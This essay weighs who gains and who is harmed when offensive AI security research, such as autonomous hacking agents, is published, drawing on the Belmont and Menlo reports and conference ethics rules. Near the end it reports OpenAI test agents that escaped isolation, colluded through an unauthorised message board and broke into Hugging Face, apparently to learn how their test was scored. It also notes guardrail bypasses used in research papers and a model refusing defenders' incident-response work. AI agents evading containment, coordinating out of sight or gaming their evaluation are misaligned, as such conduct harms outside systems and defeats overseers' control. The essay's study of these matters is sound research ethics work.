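# Who gains and who is harmed when AI offensive security research is published

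## What offensive AI security research is and what gets published

Offensive AI security research studies how well artificial intelligence can attack computer systems. Researchers at universities, AI companies, security firms and government institutes build AI systems that look for flaws in software, break into machines and move through networks. They run these systems against test targets and publish the results. Most of the work now uses large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer a written request (a prompt) with text, code or commands. Researchers nearly always give a defensive purpose for their work. Happe and Cito (2026), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, audited 54 papers that introduce AI attack systems. In 72% of them, the claimed benefit was easing the shortage of human security testers or making testing cheaper for organisations that cannot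 afford it now. However, attackers can also read the published papers.

### Flaws, attacks and authorised attacks

A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its owner does not allow. The *Vulnerability* page of the CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, lists code defects, configuration decisions and design decisions among the causes. A clinic's booking site that shows patient records to visitors who have not logged in has a vulnerability, and so does a server whose administrator never changed the factory password. An *exploit* is code or a procedure that takes advantage of the flaw, such as a script that collects the clinic's records one by one. A *patch* is a change to the software that removes the flaw, such as an update that makes the booking site check who is asking for records. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* definitions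 treat a patch as one kind of control, meaning any action or tool that removes or reduces a vulnerability. Switching the booking page off for a week would also be a control. Many flaws get a number in a public catalogue called CVE, which the *vulnerability* entry from NIST, the US standards institute, mentions as a common way of listing them.

A *zero-day vulnerability* is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to fix it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In 2025 the researcher Sean Heelan used o3, an OpenAI model, to find one in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. The model identified the flaw in eight of 100 runs of the same request, according to *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025). A *one-day vulnerability*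 is already public and has a fix, but some owners have not installed it. Heelan's flaw became a one-day for every server whose owner put off the update.

A *penetration test* is an attack that the owner of a system has authorised in order to find its weaknesses. In one of the definitions under NIST's *penetration testing* entry, testers often launch real attacks on real systems, and usually look for several vulnerabilities that together open more than any single one would. The clinic might hire a firm to see whether it can get from the booking site to the patient database. A *red-team exercise* imitates a whole attack campaign. The definitions in NIST's *red team exercise* entry make the target the organisation's mission and business processes, so the clinic's red team might start with a fake email to the reception desk and watch whether anybody reports it. (AI companies also use "red-teaming"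 for something else, the search for inputs that make a model misbehave.)

Penetration testers rarely hunt for zero-days. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe, Kaplan and Cito, 2023) cites interviews in which professionals said they spend most of their time on known vulnerabilities and insecure settings, because paid engagements are short. An AI system can therefore help penetration testers, and presumably many criminals, without discovering anything new.

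### Models and the software around them

A *model provider* is a company that trains an AI model and offers it to others. On its own, a language model only returns text. An *agent scaffold* is the software around the model that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps. Together, the model and scaffold make an agent. The scaffold built for *LLMs as Hackers*, named hackingBuddyGPT, prompts the model for a command, runs it on a test machine, returns the output to the model and prompts it again.

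In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) point out that users can replace the model a scaffold runs on after its release, and that the scaffold's author has no control over this. One agent, cochise, reportedly succeeded 16 to 25 times as often with the models that appeared around November 2025. A scaffold that looked harmless when it was published because it mostly failed can therefore become harmful with no change to its code.

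*Guardrails* are safeguards that make a model refuse or block harmful requests. They sometimes stop defenders. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's model Opus to help investigate the intrusion. Opus refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so they used an open-weight model instead.

An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama 3, is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download. A closed-weight model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can log requests and cut off a customer. Open-weight models often come with guardrails too, but anyone who has the weights can remove them. A *guardrail bypass* gets around a guardrail without removing it, for instance through a request worded so that the model does not treat it as harmful.

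### From chat assistants to agents

The field is a little over three years old, and its early results are out of date. In July 2023 Happe and Cito asked ChatGPT for attack plans and let an early prototype issue commands to a single, deliberately vulnerable Linux machine. PentestGPT, which Deng and colleagues published a month later, relied on a person to carry out the model's proposals; with GPT-4 it got into six of ten test machines. During 2024 models gained the ability to call other software directly, and Fang and colleagues reported agents that attacked websites and then exploited one-day and zero-day vulnerabilities. In 2025 the targets grew from single machines to networks, with systems such as Incalmo. By April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Real attacks developed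 in a similar way, but later. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 found that AI was not yet carrying out cyberattacks fully autonomously, according to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. By July Happe and colleagues could cite JadePuffer, which they call the first documented ransomware operation (an attack that locks up a victim's files for payment) performed entirely by a language model.

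### Offensive capability results

An *offensive capability result* is a published finding about how well an AI system can attack computer systems. *LLMs as Hackers*, which first appeared in 2023, reports a typical one in its 2025 revision. The researchers set up simulated Linux machines, each with one vulnerability of a known type. Each model started with an ordinary user's access and had to become administrator, which testers call privilege escalation.

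GPT-4-Turbo exploited between 33% and 83% of the vulnerabilities, GPT-3.5-Turbo between 16% and 50%, and Llama 3 between 0% and 33%. Human professionals exploited 75%. Happe and colleagues call GPT-4-Turbo's performance comparable to the humans', which is fair only for the runs where it had help, since it reached 33% unaided and 83% with high-level guidance. Defenders most needed to know about this dependence on guidance, which the phrase "comparable to human testers" leaves out. All three models are long out of date, but researchers still report results as a success rate on a set of tasks under stated conditions.

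People confuse such results with other kinds of publication, most often with the report of a single software flaw. In November 2024 Google disclosed a memory error that its AI agent Big Sleep had found in SQLite, a widely used database program. Such a report concerns one product from one maker, and the matter is largely settled once users have the patch. It also suits *coordinated disclosure*, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes after the maker has had time to fix the flaw.

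When an AI agent attacks whatever weaknesses it finds, there is no single software maker to warn. Happe and colleagues compare building such an agent to teaching students penetration testing, and conclude that disclosure before release is practically infeasible. That seems right for software makers, but they overlook the model provider. In three of the 54 papers in the 2026 audit, researchers contacted a provider about dangerous capabilities they had observed. Only one of the 54 reported a new vulnerability in ordinary software.

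A guardrail bypass is a finding about whether a model will comply with a request, which is separate from whether it has the skill to attack a network. The model provider is the one who can fix a bypass. Compliance and skill get confused because researchers sometimes need a bypass to study skill. In nine of the 54 papers, they used one to get their agent working, and in three more they chose a model with weaker guardrails.

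OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports that describe what real attackers did, based on records of abuse on their own services. In the reports up to 2025, Happe and Cito found attackers using language models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, debugging malicious software and writing deceptive emails, but found no new methods of attack. Each provider can report only the misuse it catches on its own services, so threat reports show the minimum extent of real misuse. A capability result comes from a test and may describe something no criminal has tried yet, so neither kind of evidence can replace the other.

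### What a publication can contain

Two papers can report the same success rate but give readers very different material. The table is ordered roughly from least to most directly usable.

| What authors publish | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A success rate | Judge how urgent the threat is and which systems to protect first | Learn that the attack works and which model to try |
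| A description of the method | See which steps to block or watch for | Rebuild the system, given skill and time |
| A benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with scoring) | Track each new model on the same tasks | Tune a private agent until it scores well |
| Prompts and logs | Check the authors' claims and learn what an AI-led attack looks like from inside | Reuse the wording, including any guardrail bypass, and skip the dead ends |
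| Working code | Test their own systems and try out countermeasures | Point it at someone else's systems and swap in a newer model |
| A trained model | Run tests privately, with no provider to refuse them | Do the same, with no provider to notice or withdraw access |

The order is not strict. A detailed method may be more useful to an expert than a benchmark, and turning a method into a working tool takes less work now that AI can write much of the code. Publications also combine several kinds of material. *LLMs as Hackers* came with the scaffold's source code, the test machines and the recorded runs, so it covers almost the whole table.

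Once working code is published, readers no longer have to build anything. An exploit for one flaw becomes less useful as owners install the patch, whereas an agent's code stays useful and improves with each better model. Authors often build in limits, such as requiring a human to approve each command. Happe and colleagues describe these as protection against accidents, since a malicious user can approve the attack. If the code needs a closed-weight model, the model's provider may still notice the attack or refuse to assist, but if an open-weight model is good enough, no provider can intervene. Until recently, most open-weight models were not good enough, though Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small models achieve competitive results.

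Trained models are published least often. Happe and Cito noted in 2025 that developers of language models tuned for security work typically did not release them, and that the released ones lacked abilities such as calling tools.

In their 2026 audit of 54 papers, Happe and Cito found that 39% released source code and another 11% printed their offensive prompts without the full code, so half of the papers published something an attacker could reuse. Another 7% withheld the code for stated security reasons or limited it to *gated access*, meaning release to vetted users only. The remaining 43% did not mention availability. These figures cover only papers whose main contribution is an attacking agent, because the audit excluded benchmarks and pure capability evaluations. They are also based on what the papers state, so they would miss code that an author posted later without mentioning it.

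### Dual use and information hazards

The table has two columns because the material is *dual use*, meaning it serves both defenders and attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the standard example, which is tools that detect software vulnerabilities and may also help malicious actors find and exploit them. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the wild. An attacker with an equally good agent could have used it to find that flaw.

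The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term *information hazard*, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This differs from dual use, which is a property of a thing and includes its benefits, because the definition covers only the risk of letting something be known. A scanning tool that every attacker already owns is dual use, but another article about it adds almost no hazard. A burglar's knowledge of where a family keeps its money, which is Bostrom's own example, is a hazard with no defensive use. An inflated success rate may frighten people into bad decisions, but it is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense because it is false.

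Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by the kind of information passed on. In a *data hazard*, the danger lies in specifics, such as the blueprint of a weapon. Working code and model weights belong in this category. In an *idea hazard*, a general idea is enough, because a capable reader can work out the details. Bostrom adds that sometimes just showing that something is possible makes others more likely to repeat it. Even a success rate published without further detail is therefore of some use to attackers. It was probably more useful in 2023, when it was an open question whether a chatbot could take over a machine, than after JadePuffer. Attackers can now use a new rate mostly to choose a model and a kind of target.

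A paper whose agent uses only well-known attacks can still help an adversary, through what Bostrom calls an *attention hazard*. An adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm, so pointing to the most promising ones helps even when all of them are public. But Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire by drawing attention to it. He describes only how true information can do harm, and expressly leaves aside how common or serious those harms are and how they compare with the benefits.

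## Beneficence: weighing expected harm against expected benefit

Researchers who want to publish an offensive capability result have to weigh the harm it may do against the good. This comparison falls under *beneficence*, the ethical principle that research should avoid harm, increase probable benefits and reduce probable harms. The principle comes from medicine, and computer security researchers adapted it in 2012.

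### From the Belmont Report to the Menlo Report

The National Research Act of 1974 created a US commission to identify ethical principles for research on human beings. The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979, which the US health department (HHS) publishes online as *Read the Belmont Report*, names respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the basic principles. The commission treated beneficence as an obligation, although in everyday speech the word often means kindness beyond duty. Its two rules for beneficence are that researchers should do no harm, and that they should maximise possible benefits and minimise possible harms.

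These rules can conflict. The commission cited the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who thought it wrong to injure one person however much others might gain. But it noted that researchers sometimes have to expose people to risk to learn what is harmful. So it left researchers to decide when the benefits justify the risk and when to give the benefits up.

The commission noted that people use "risk" for both the chance of a harm and its severity, whereas "benefit" does not express probability. An author who writes that the risk of misuse is low and the benefit to defenders is large may therefore be comparing the probability of harm with the size of a benefit that could be just as unlikely. A proper assessment in the commission's sense considers the probability and magnitude of both harm and benefit.

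Dittrich and Kenneally (2012), who led a working group funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, applied these principles to research on computers and networks in *The Menlo Report* and added a fourth, respect for law and public interest. The report summarises beneficence as maximising *probable* benefits and minimising *probable* harms. The Belmont commission had asked for probabilities in its guidance on assessing risk, but *The Menlo Report* put the word in the principle itself. The word matters for attack research because almost any paper about breaking into computers could possibly help somebody shut down a hospital, however unlikely that is.

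A larger change was in whom researchers must consider. US rules define a human subject roughly as a living person whom a researcher interacts with or holds private information about. Research on an agent that attacks a test machine in a laboratory has no human subjects by this definition, so an ethics board that applied it strictly would find nobody to protect. Yet a criminal might use the published code a year later to steal a clinic's patient records. Dittrich and Kenneally therefore ask whether research could harm anyone, including people it doesn't study. They use the term *stakeholder* for any person or group that the research or its publication affects.

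The list of stakeholders includes malicious actors because they read published results too, but an attacker's profit does not count as a benefit. Researchers take attackers into account by working out what they could do with a paper and limiting that harm. Authors may not count their own gains either, such as a prize or a job offer, since only benefits to society can justify a risk to individuals.

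### What the other principles require

Suppose a university team has built an agent that can break into the booking systems of small clinics and is deciding whether to publish the code.

*Non-maleficence* is the duty not to do harm. The Belmont and Menlo reports include it in beneficence, but *A principlist framework for cybersecurity ethics* (Formosa, Wilson and Richards, 2021) lists it separately. Under its definition, nobody should use security technology to harm people intentionally or to make lives worse overall. The team intends no harm, so only the second part applies, and the team must still weigh harms against benefits to judge it. Listing non-maleficence separately is still useful because it keeps the harm visible when the benefits are large.

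*Respect for persons*, roughly what Formosa and colleagues call autonomy, means letting people decide for themselves. The Belmont Report counts it as disrespect to withhold information that someone needs for a considered judgement, unless there are compelling reasons to do so. This gives the clinics, and perhaps their patients, a claim to hear about the danger even if hearing about it does not make them safer, but it does not give anybody a claim to the working code.

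*Justice* concerns who receives the benefits of research and who bears its burdens. One of the commission's examples was the nineteenth-century hospital, where poor ward patients served as research subjects while the improved care went mainly to private patients. The team would have a similar problem if the paper helped large hospitals improve their defences while small clinics suffered the attacks without benefiting.

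*Respect for law and public interest* requires the team to check the law, be open about its methods and results, and be accountable for its actions. Openness is a reason to publish, though Dittrich and Kenneally let beneficence limit how much data researchers release. Formosa and colleagues omit this fourth principle from their summary of the Menlo Report, but their own principle of *explicability* imposes many of the same duties because it covers transparency and accountability.

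These principles have no fixed order of importance. Loi and Christen (2020), in *Ethical Frameworks for Cybersecurity*, compare them to what the philosopher W. D. Ross called prima facie duties, which hold unless a stronger duty overrides them. No higher rule settles in advance which duty is stronger. The team could therefore find that publication does more good than harm and still have to hold back, perhaps because it promised confidentiality to the clinics that let it test the agent.

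### The weighing as a formula

Neither report contains a formula. The Belmont commission expected that quantitative techniques would rarely be available, but it wanted researchers to come as close as they could to a systematic, non-arbitrary analysis. A formula helps with that even when the numbers are rough, because it shows which quantities an author has to estimate. For each group:

**net effect on the group = Σ [P(outcome if published) − P(outcome if not published)] × value of the outcome to the group**

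The sign Σ means "add up", here over all the outcomes that publication might make more or less likely. P stands for probability, and a harm has a negative value. The total is the sum over the groups:

**total effect = Σ net effect on each group**

Suppose a clinic has a 5% chance of a breach this year, and a breach would cost it $200,000. Its expected loss is $10,000. If publishing a paper raises the chance to 5.5%, the expected loss rises to $11,000. Only the additional $1,000 should be counted as harm from the paper, because the other $10,000 reflects break-ins that criminals would have committed without it.

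The *counterfactual effect* of publishing a result is the difference between what happens if it is published and what would have happened otherwise. Harm should therefore be measured by how much publication changes its probability, not by the absolute risk. The same applies to benefits. If a clinic was about to replace its server anyway, the improvement is not a benefit of publication.

The effects of publishing a paper are measured against what would have happened without it, which may differ from the present. If attacks are becoming more common and the clinic's risk would have reached 6% anyway, a rise from 5% to 6% after publication is not evidence that the paper caused harm. If another team would have published the same result six months later, publishing now only changes what happens in those six months.

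Formosa and colleagues make a similar comparison when they discuss a software maker that knows about a flaw but fails to fix it. They think public disclosure may then be appropriate if, among other conditions, it does not make exploitation much more likely. Even a very dangerous flaw can meet that condition when criminals are already exploiting it.

### An invented example with 1,000 organisations

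The numbers in this example are invented. Each of 1,000 organisations faces a 5% risk of a breach per year, so together they expect 50 breaches. A team publishes an attacking agent, and everyone's risk rises by a tenth, to 5.5%. Organisations that act on the findings then cut their risk by a fifth, to 4.4%. The table gives expected breaches per year with and without publication.

| Share that act | Among those that act | Among those that do not | Total |
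| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | none | 50 → 55 | 50 → 55 |
| 30% | 15 → 13.2 | 35 → 38.5 | 50 → 51.7 |
| 60% | 30 → 26.4 | 20 → 22 | 50 → 48.4 |
| 100% | 50 → 44 | none | 50 → 44 |

If publication raises the risk of a breach by 10% and acting on the findings cuts it by 20%, publication does net harm if 30% of organisations act and net good if 60% do. The break-even share is about 45%. In general, this share is *r* / ((1 + *r*) × *c*), where *r* is the fraction by which publication raises risk and *c* is the fraction by which acting on the findings cuts it. The result is sensitive to *r*. With *c* still at 0.2, the break-even share is 24% if publication raises risk by 5%, and 83% if it raises risk by 20%. With a rise of 25%, every organisation would have to act to bring breaches back to 50.

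The table also leaves out delay. Dittrich and Kenneally observe that the benefit of publishing a vulnerability depends on time, because attackers may exploit the information faster than defenders can respond. Suppose 60% of the organisations act, but need six months to do it. Their average risk in the first year is then 4.95%, and the total for that year is 51.7 breaches, the same as if only 30% had acted at once. In the second year, the total falls to the expected 48.4. The two-year total is 100.1 breaches, compared with 100 without publication, so the second year's reduction does not quite offset the first year's increase.

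If 60% of the organisations act without delay, those 600 expect 3.6 fewer breaches between them, and the other 400 expect 22 instead of 20. The total falls by 1.6, but this raises a question of justice because the 400 are worse off so that others can be safer.

Whether that is unjust depends largely on why they did not act. An organisation that ignored a free and easy fix has a much weaker complaint than a clinic with no technical staff. Loi and Christen describe theories of justice under which it is wrong, other things being equal, to impose a risk on already vulnerable people when less vulnerable people could bear it. They point out that losing €500 may leave a poor person economically insecure.

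Vulnerability can also change whether publication does more good than harm. If a breach at one of the 400 does more than 1.8 times as much harm as a breach at one of the 600, publication does net harm even though the number of breaches falls. If, before publication, authors get the fix to the organisations least able to find it on their own, more organisations act and fewer are harmed for the benefit of the rest.

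### Other ways to judge the same numbers

Adding up effects across groups is *consequentialist* reasoning, in which the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. *Deontological* reasoning starts from duties and rights. *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) presents cases in which the two lead to different decisions. In one, researchers find a flaw in a wireless medical implant whose maker has gone out of business, so nobody can patch it. The case stipulates that no attacker will ever exploit the flaw, but if patients hear about it, some may have the implant removed and lose its health benefits. A consequentialist would keep quiet, while someone who starts from the patients' right to be informed would tell them.

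Kohno and colleagues take no side. Their practical point is that members of a conference committee can argue at length over whether a paper is ethical without noticing that some of them are weighing outcomes and others are defending rights.

Loi and Christen discuss several rules for judging risk, and these rules lead to different conclusions in the example of the 1,000 organisations.

Under an absolute rights-based rule, an act is wrong if it has any chance of violating someone's right. If organisations have a right not to be exposed to attack, the team must not publish, even if 99% of those organisations would act. Loi and Christen find such a rule too demanding, because almost any innocent act has some tiny chance of ending in disaster. A milder version prohibits only acts whose probability of violating a right exceeds a certain limit. Publication adds half a percentage point to the risk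 faced by each organisation that does not act, but any particular limit is hard to justify.

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, however improbable that outcome. The worst outcome here, a breach at all 1,000 organisations, could happen with or without publication, so publishing and withholding tie under maximin.

*Contractualism*, which Loi and Christen take from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, compares the strongest complaint that any individual could make against each option, rather than adding up gains and losses. In the version that multiplies harms by their probability, an organisation that does not act can complain that publication raises its risk by 0.5 percentage points. An organisation that would have acted can complain that secrecy leaves its risk 0.6 points higher than publication would. The second complaint is stronger, so the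 team should publish even if only 30% act and total breaches go up. It should publish even if one organisation acts and 999 do not. This is hard to accept, which suggests that small changes in risk across many parties should be added up.

Rights apply more clearly to how the research is conducted than to whether it should be published. A team that tests its agent on a clinic's live server without permission wrongs the clinic, even if the expected benefit of publication exceeds the expected harm. But as Loi and Christen argue, anyone who wants to protect a right from risky acts still has to estimate how likely a violation is.

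### Unknown probabilities and harms without a common unit

The example worked because its numbers were given, but real authors seldom know how much their paper will help attackers. Dittrich and Kenneally concede that computer researchers are particularly bad at foreseeing probable benefits. If an author can only say that publication will raise risk by between 2% and 20%, and the other numbers stay the same, the break-even share could be anywhere from 10% to 83%. The author then cannot tell whether action by half the organisations would be enough.

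One reply is that an author who publishes without any numbers is still betting that the benefits are larger. Break-even analysis also replaces a question that nobody can answer, how many breaches the paper will cause, with an easier one, whether more than a certain share of organisations will plausibly act. That is good enough when the plausible share is far above or below break-even. When it is close, the calculation does not settle the matter, but the author knows which number to investigate. The Belmont commission set a modest standard: assessors should say how they arrived at their estimates and check them against known facts and available studies.

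It is also unclear how to add up harms as different as a lost afternoon, a stolen medical record and a death. Formosa and colleagues ask how to weigh financial benefits against well-being, but leave the question open. Loi and Christen describe a hospital infected with ransomware. If a response team stops the infection from spreading, the ransomware will damage data and a patient may die. If the team waits, a great many other people may each lose about €500. Anyone who puts a finite price on a life has to accept that enough losses of €500 outweigh it. Many people reject that conclusion, and some philosophers deny that such different values can be measured on a single scale.

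Authors can avoid part of this problem by reporting each kind of harm separately. If publication reduces every kind, they don't need an exchange rate between them. If it reduces some and increases others, they can at least state the exchange rate at which the verdict changes, like the factor of 1.8 for breaches at the weaker organisations. Readers can then apply their own values. When the harms include deaths, a single total in dollars hides the most important judgement.

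### Authors who judge their own work

The person who makes these estimates usually wants to publish. *Applying Ethical Principles to Information and Communication Technology Research* (Dittrich, Kenneally and Bailey, 2013), a companion to the Menlo Report, notes that ethics can conflict with the pressure to publish, get tenure and deliver what a grant application promised. In the invented example, an author who assumes that publication raises risk by 5% instead of 10% lowers the break-even share from 45% to 24%, and no reader could prove that assumption wrong.

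The Menlo Report asks authors to meet the standard of a reasonable researcher, someone with the knowledge and judgement their community expects. It also makes researchers, not reviewers, responsible for identifying plausible risks. Kohno and colleagues warn against choosing an ethical framework to justify a decision already made, and say that researchers must accept that the answer is sometimes no. This is sound advice, but it relies on researchers to follow it despite their conflict of interest.

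The obvious remedy is outside review, and some security conferences now have ethics committees for it, but reviewers make mistakes too. Kohno and colleagues recall a team that submitted deliberately flawed code to open-source projects to test whether they were vulnerable to such an attack. Both the researchers and their university's ethics board failed to see that this was research on human beings. Open-source developers and other researchers judged the experiment unethical, and the team withdrew its paper. Dittrich and Kenneally likewise worry that ethics boards lack the technical expertise to recognise risky computer research. A reviewer who knows the field is more likely to catch a convenient assumption, especially if authors have to state how much they assumed the risk would rise and what share of organisations they assumed would act.

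### The unilateralist's curse

Honest and careful authors still face a collective problem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, consider situations in which several people want only the common good and each can take a step that affects all the others. If each acts on their own judgement alone, someone takes the step more often than is optimal.

Suppose several teams have the same result, and publishing it would do more harm than good. Each team has a 10% chance of misjudging this and publishing. The chance that the result comes out is 10% with one team, 41% with five and 88% with twenty, because every team has to judge correctly for it to stay unpublished. No team is reckless, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, recalls the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may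 have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

The figures apply to teams that err independently. Teams that read the same papers and test the same models tend to make the same mistakes, so the real increase is probably smaller. But counterfactual reasoning can make things worse. Each of the twenty teams may think that another team will publish anyway, so its own paper changes nothing. If they all think so, the result gets published even though no team wanted to be the cause.

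*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), the later journal version, proposes a norm that discourages people from acting alone in such cases. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, suggests deciding as a group, deliberating with others before acting, or making a habit of deferring to the rest of the group. In the example, if five teams decide by majority vote, the chance of a wrong publication drops from 41% to less than 1%. Giving each team a veto would be too cautious, because the most pessimistic team would decide. But teams with unpublished results often don't know about each other, so a vote is rarely possible. A team can more easily show the result to a few independent experts and hold back if most of them expect net harm.

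Critics doubt that people need more conformity. The essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record does not clearly support their principle. A blog post, *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), suggests that people may already conform by instinct to about the right degree, in which case a deliberate effort to conform would make them conform too much.

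That second objection has little force for attack research. Half of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit released code or prompts that an attacker could reuse, so an author who follows colleagues by instinct will quite often release them too. Deferring to other people's judgement of the particular result helps against the curse. Asking for that judgement delays the findings for defenders, but a team that waits can still publish later, while code can't be recalled once others have copied it.

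## Stakeholder analysis: the procedure and a published example

In a *stakeholder analysis*, authors list everyone the research or its publication may affect, describe the effects on each, and explain why they went ahead. Reviewers can then challenge assumptions that would otherwise go unstated. USENIX Security, one of the main academic conferences in the field, required an analysis from every paper submitted for 2026, unless the authors could justify a different approach. USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) allows up to one page for the analysis and lets the chairs reject a paper without review if that page is missing or inadequate.

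### The steps

The university team whose agent can break into the booking systems of small clinics must first list the stakeholders. Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers*, separate *direct* stakeholders, who are involved in the research, from *indirect* ones, who are not involved but may be affected by it. The direct stakeholders here include the team, the clinics that agreed to a test, the administrators of their servers and the patients whose records are in the database. The indirect stakeholders include other clinics with the same software, their patients, the model provider and any criminal who reads the paper. The guide lists 13 categories of stakeholders, including software maintainers, vulnerable populations, public institutions and other researchers who may build on the work.

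The line between direct and indirect stakeholders is blurry. Davis and colleagues count attackers as indirect stakeholders in their general list, but as direct stakeholders in two worked examples from their own laboratory, an interview study and a defence against flawed software libraries. In another example, a tool that tests the network software in small devices, attackers are direct stakeholders in the text and indirect ones in the summary table. The label hardly matters as long as attackers are on the list. Listing them for the testing tool brought up a risk that is easy to miss. Even after the makers have fixed every flaw the researchers found, an attacker can run the same tool on other software and find new ones.

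The team then describes how its procedures and the publication affect each stakeholder, now and in the future. USENIX counts violations of rights as harms even when nobody suffers a tangible loss. For example, if the agent reads real patient records during a test, it violates the patients' privacy even if the team deletes its copy soon afterward.

For each harm, the team names a *mitigation*, a step that lowers it. Testing on a copy of the booking system filled with invented patients removes the privacy problem. Warning the maker of the booking software reduces the danger to other clinics. A skilled criminal could still rebuild the agent from the paper, and USENIX expects authors to report such remaining harms too.

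Finally, the team justifies both its decision to do the research and its decision to publish it. If either rests on guesses about how likely an outcome is, USENIX encourages authors to state and defend those guesses. It does not accept the argument that earlier papers did the same thing, because defenders may learn little today from an attack that would have taught them a lot a few years ago. Approval by a university ethics board is not enough either. Authors also have to be prepared to leave the research undone or unpublished.

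Davis and colleagues advise starting the analysis as soon as a project has a goal and repeating it when the methods are settled, while changes are still easy to make. They also worry that the new rules could discourage attack research. Criminals and state hackers answer to no ethics board, so defenders could fall further behind if researchers hold back. They want reviewers to assess harms to real stakeholders and not "overblown hypothetical ones". That is reasonable, but their guide doesn't explain how to tell the two apart, because it covers only how to identify stakeholders and leaves the weighing to other works.

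### Harm from doing the research and harm from publishing it

The decisions to run the tests and to publish the results need separate justifications because they can hurt different people and call for different precautions. If the agent crashes a clinic's server during a test, patients cannot book appointments that day, even if the team never publishes its paper. Isolating the laboratory can prevent that harm, but it does not stop a criminal from using the published code a year later.

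Kohno and colleagues describe a case in which researchers' automated crawls make insulin pumps crash. In one variation, the researchers knew crashes were possible but went ahead because they thought the results would help get the paper accepted. In another, they took the same risk, but no pumps crashed. In a third, they took the risk, and the conference committee strongly believes that people will be harmed if the findings stay secret. That committee has to choose between rewarding reckless research and withholding information that would protect people.

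USENIX says researchers who discover afterwards that their work did harm should admit it, document it and describe what they have done to repair it, although the committee may still reject the paper. USENIX considers it unethical for researchers to foresee the harm, go ahead anyway and then write advice on how others could avoid it.

Research can do harm before anyone publishes it, as an incident in July 2026 showed. From 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents that were being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly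 to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

The break-in was entirely a harm of conducting the research, so keeping the test results secret would not have spared Hugging Face anything. An ethics statement limited to publication would not have covered the danger, and a list of the test's intended participants might not have either. Happe and Cito recommend consulting an ethics board whenever an agent reaches its target over the public internet, because an accident can then affect outsiders who never consented. The Hugging Face case suggests a broader rule that authors should list the owners of every system the agent could reach if its containment failed.

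Whether to publish an account of the attack was a separate decision. Other companies run similar tests and need to know that agents can get around isolation and coordinate. Attackers also learn that large groups of agents can work together this way, but Hugging Face had already made the intrusion public, so withholding the later reports would have kept more information from test designers than from attackers. The case for publishing looks strong, even though the test went badly wrong.

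The distinction gets harder to apply once a team publishes working code. A student who runs that code without proper isolation could cause an accident like OpenAI's. The accident would be a harm of conducting research from the student's perspective and a harm of publication from the team's, even though nobody meant to attack anyone. The team could make such an accident less likely by having the code refuse to run outside a test network by default.

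### What six conferences require

Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. The table covers the four with detailed rules. "Conditional" means the conference requires the item only in some cases, or encourages but does not require it.

| Conference | Separate ethics section | Weighing of benefits and harms | Mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USENIX Security | Required | Required | Required |
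| IEEE S&P | Required | Conditional | Conditional |
| NDSS | Conditional | Required | Conditional |
| ACM CCS | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |

CCS refers authors whose papers raise ethical issues to the USENIX rules for details, so those rules influence more than one conference. The other two conferences, IEEE EuroS&P and ACM AsiaCCS, have only one or two sentences on ethics. Of these two, only EuroS&P requires authors to weigh benefits against harms. All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that don't comply.

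The same paper about an attacking agent could therefore need a full stakeholder analysis at one conference and almost nothing at another. Authors can also post a paper online without submitting it to any conference, and many in this field do.

Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will reduce harm much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing stakeholders and dangers without preventing anything. USENIX does ask for mitigations, but its openness policy makes release the default, even for attack code. Authors have to share the code and data behind their results when they submit the paper, or explain why they can't. If they share them, acceptance depends on their keeping the material public. USENIX lists the risk that attackers will use a method before defences are in place as a valid reason to withhold material, but a team has to argue for that exception.

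### How researchers say they weigh harm and benefit

In *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research*, Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) examined all 1,154 papers that USENIX Security, S&P, NDSS and CCS published in 2024, when none of the four conferences required a discussion of ethics. They found no such discussion in 839 papers. Many of those were theoretical or proposed better system designs, so a missing discussion doesn't necessarily mean that the researchers ignored a danger.

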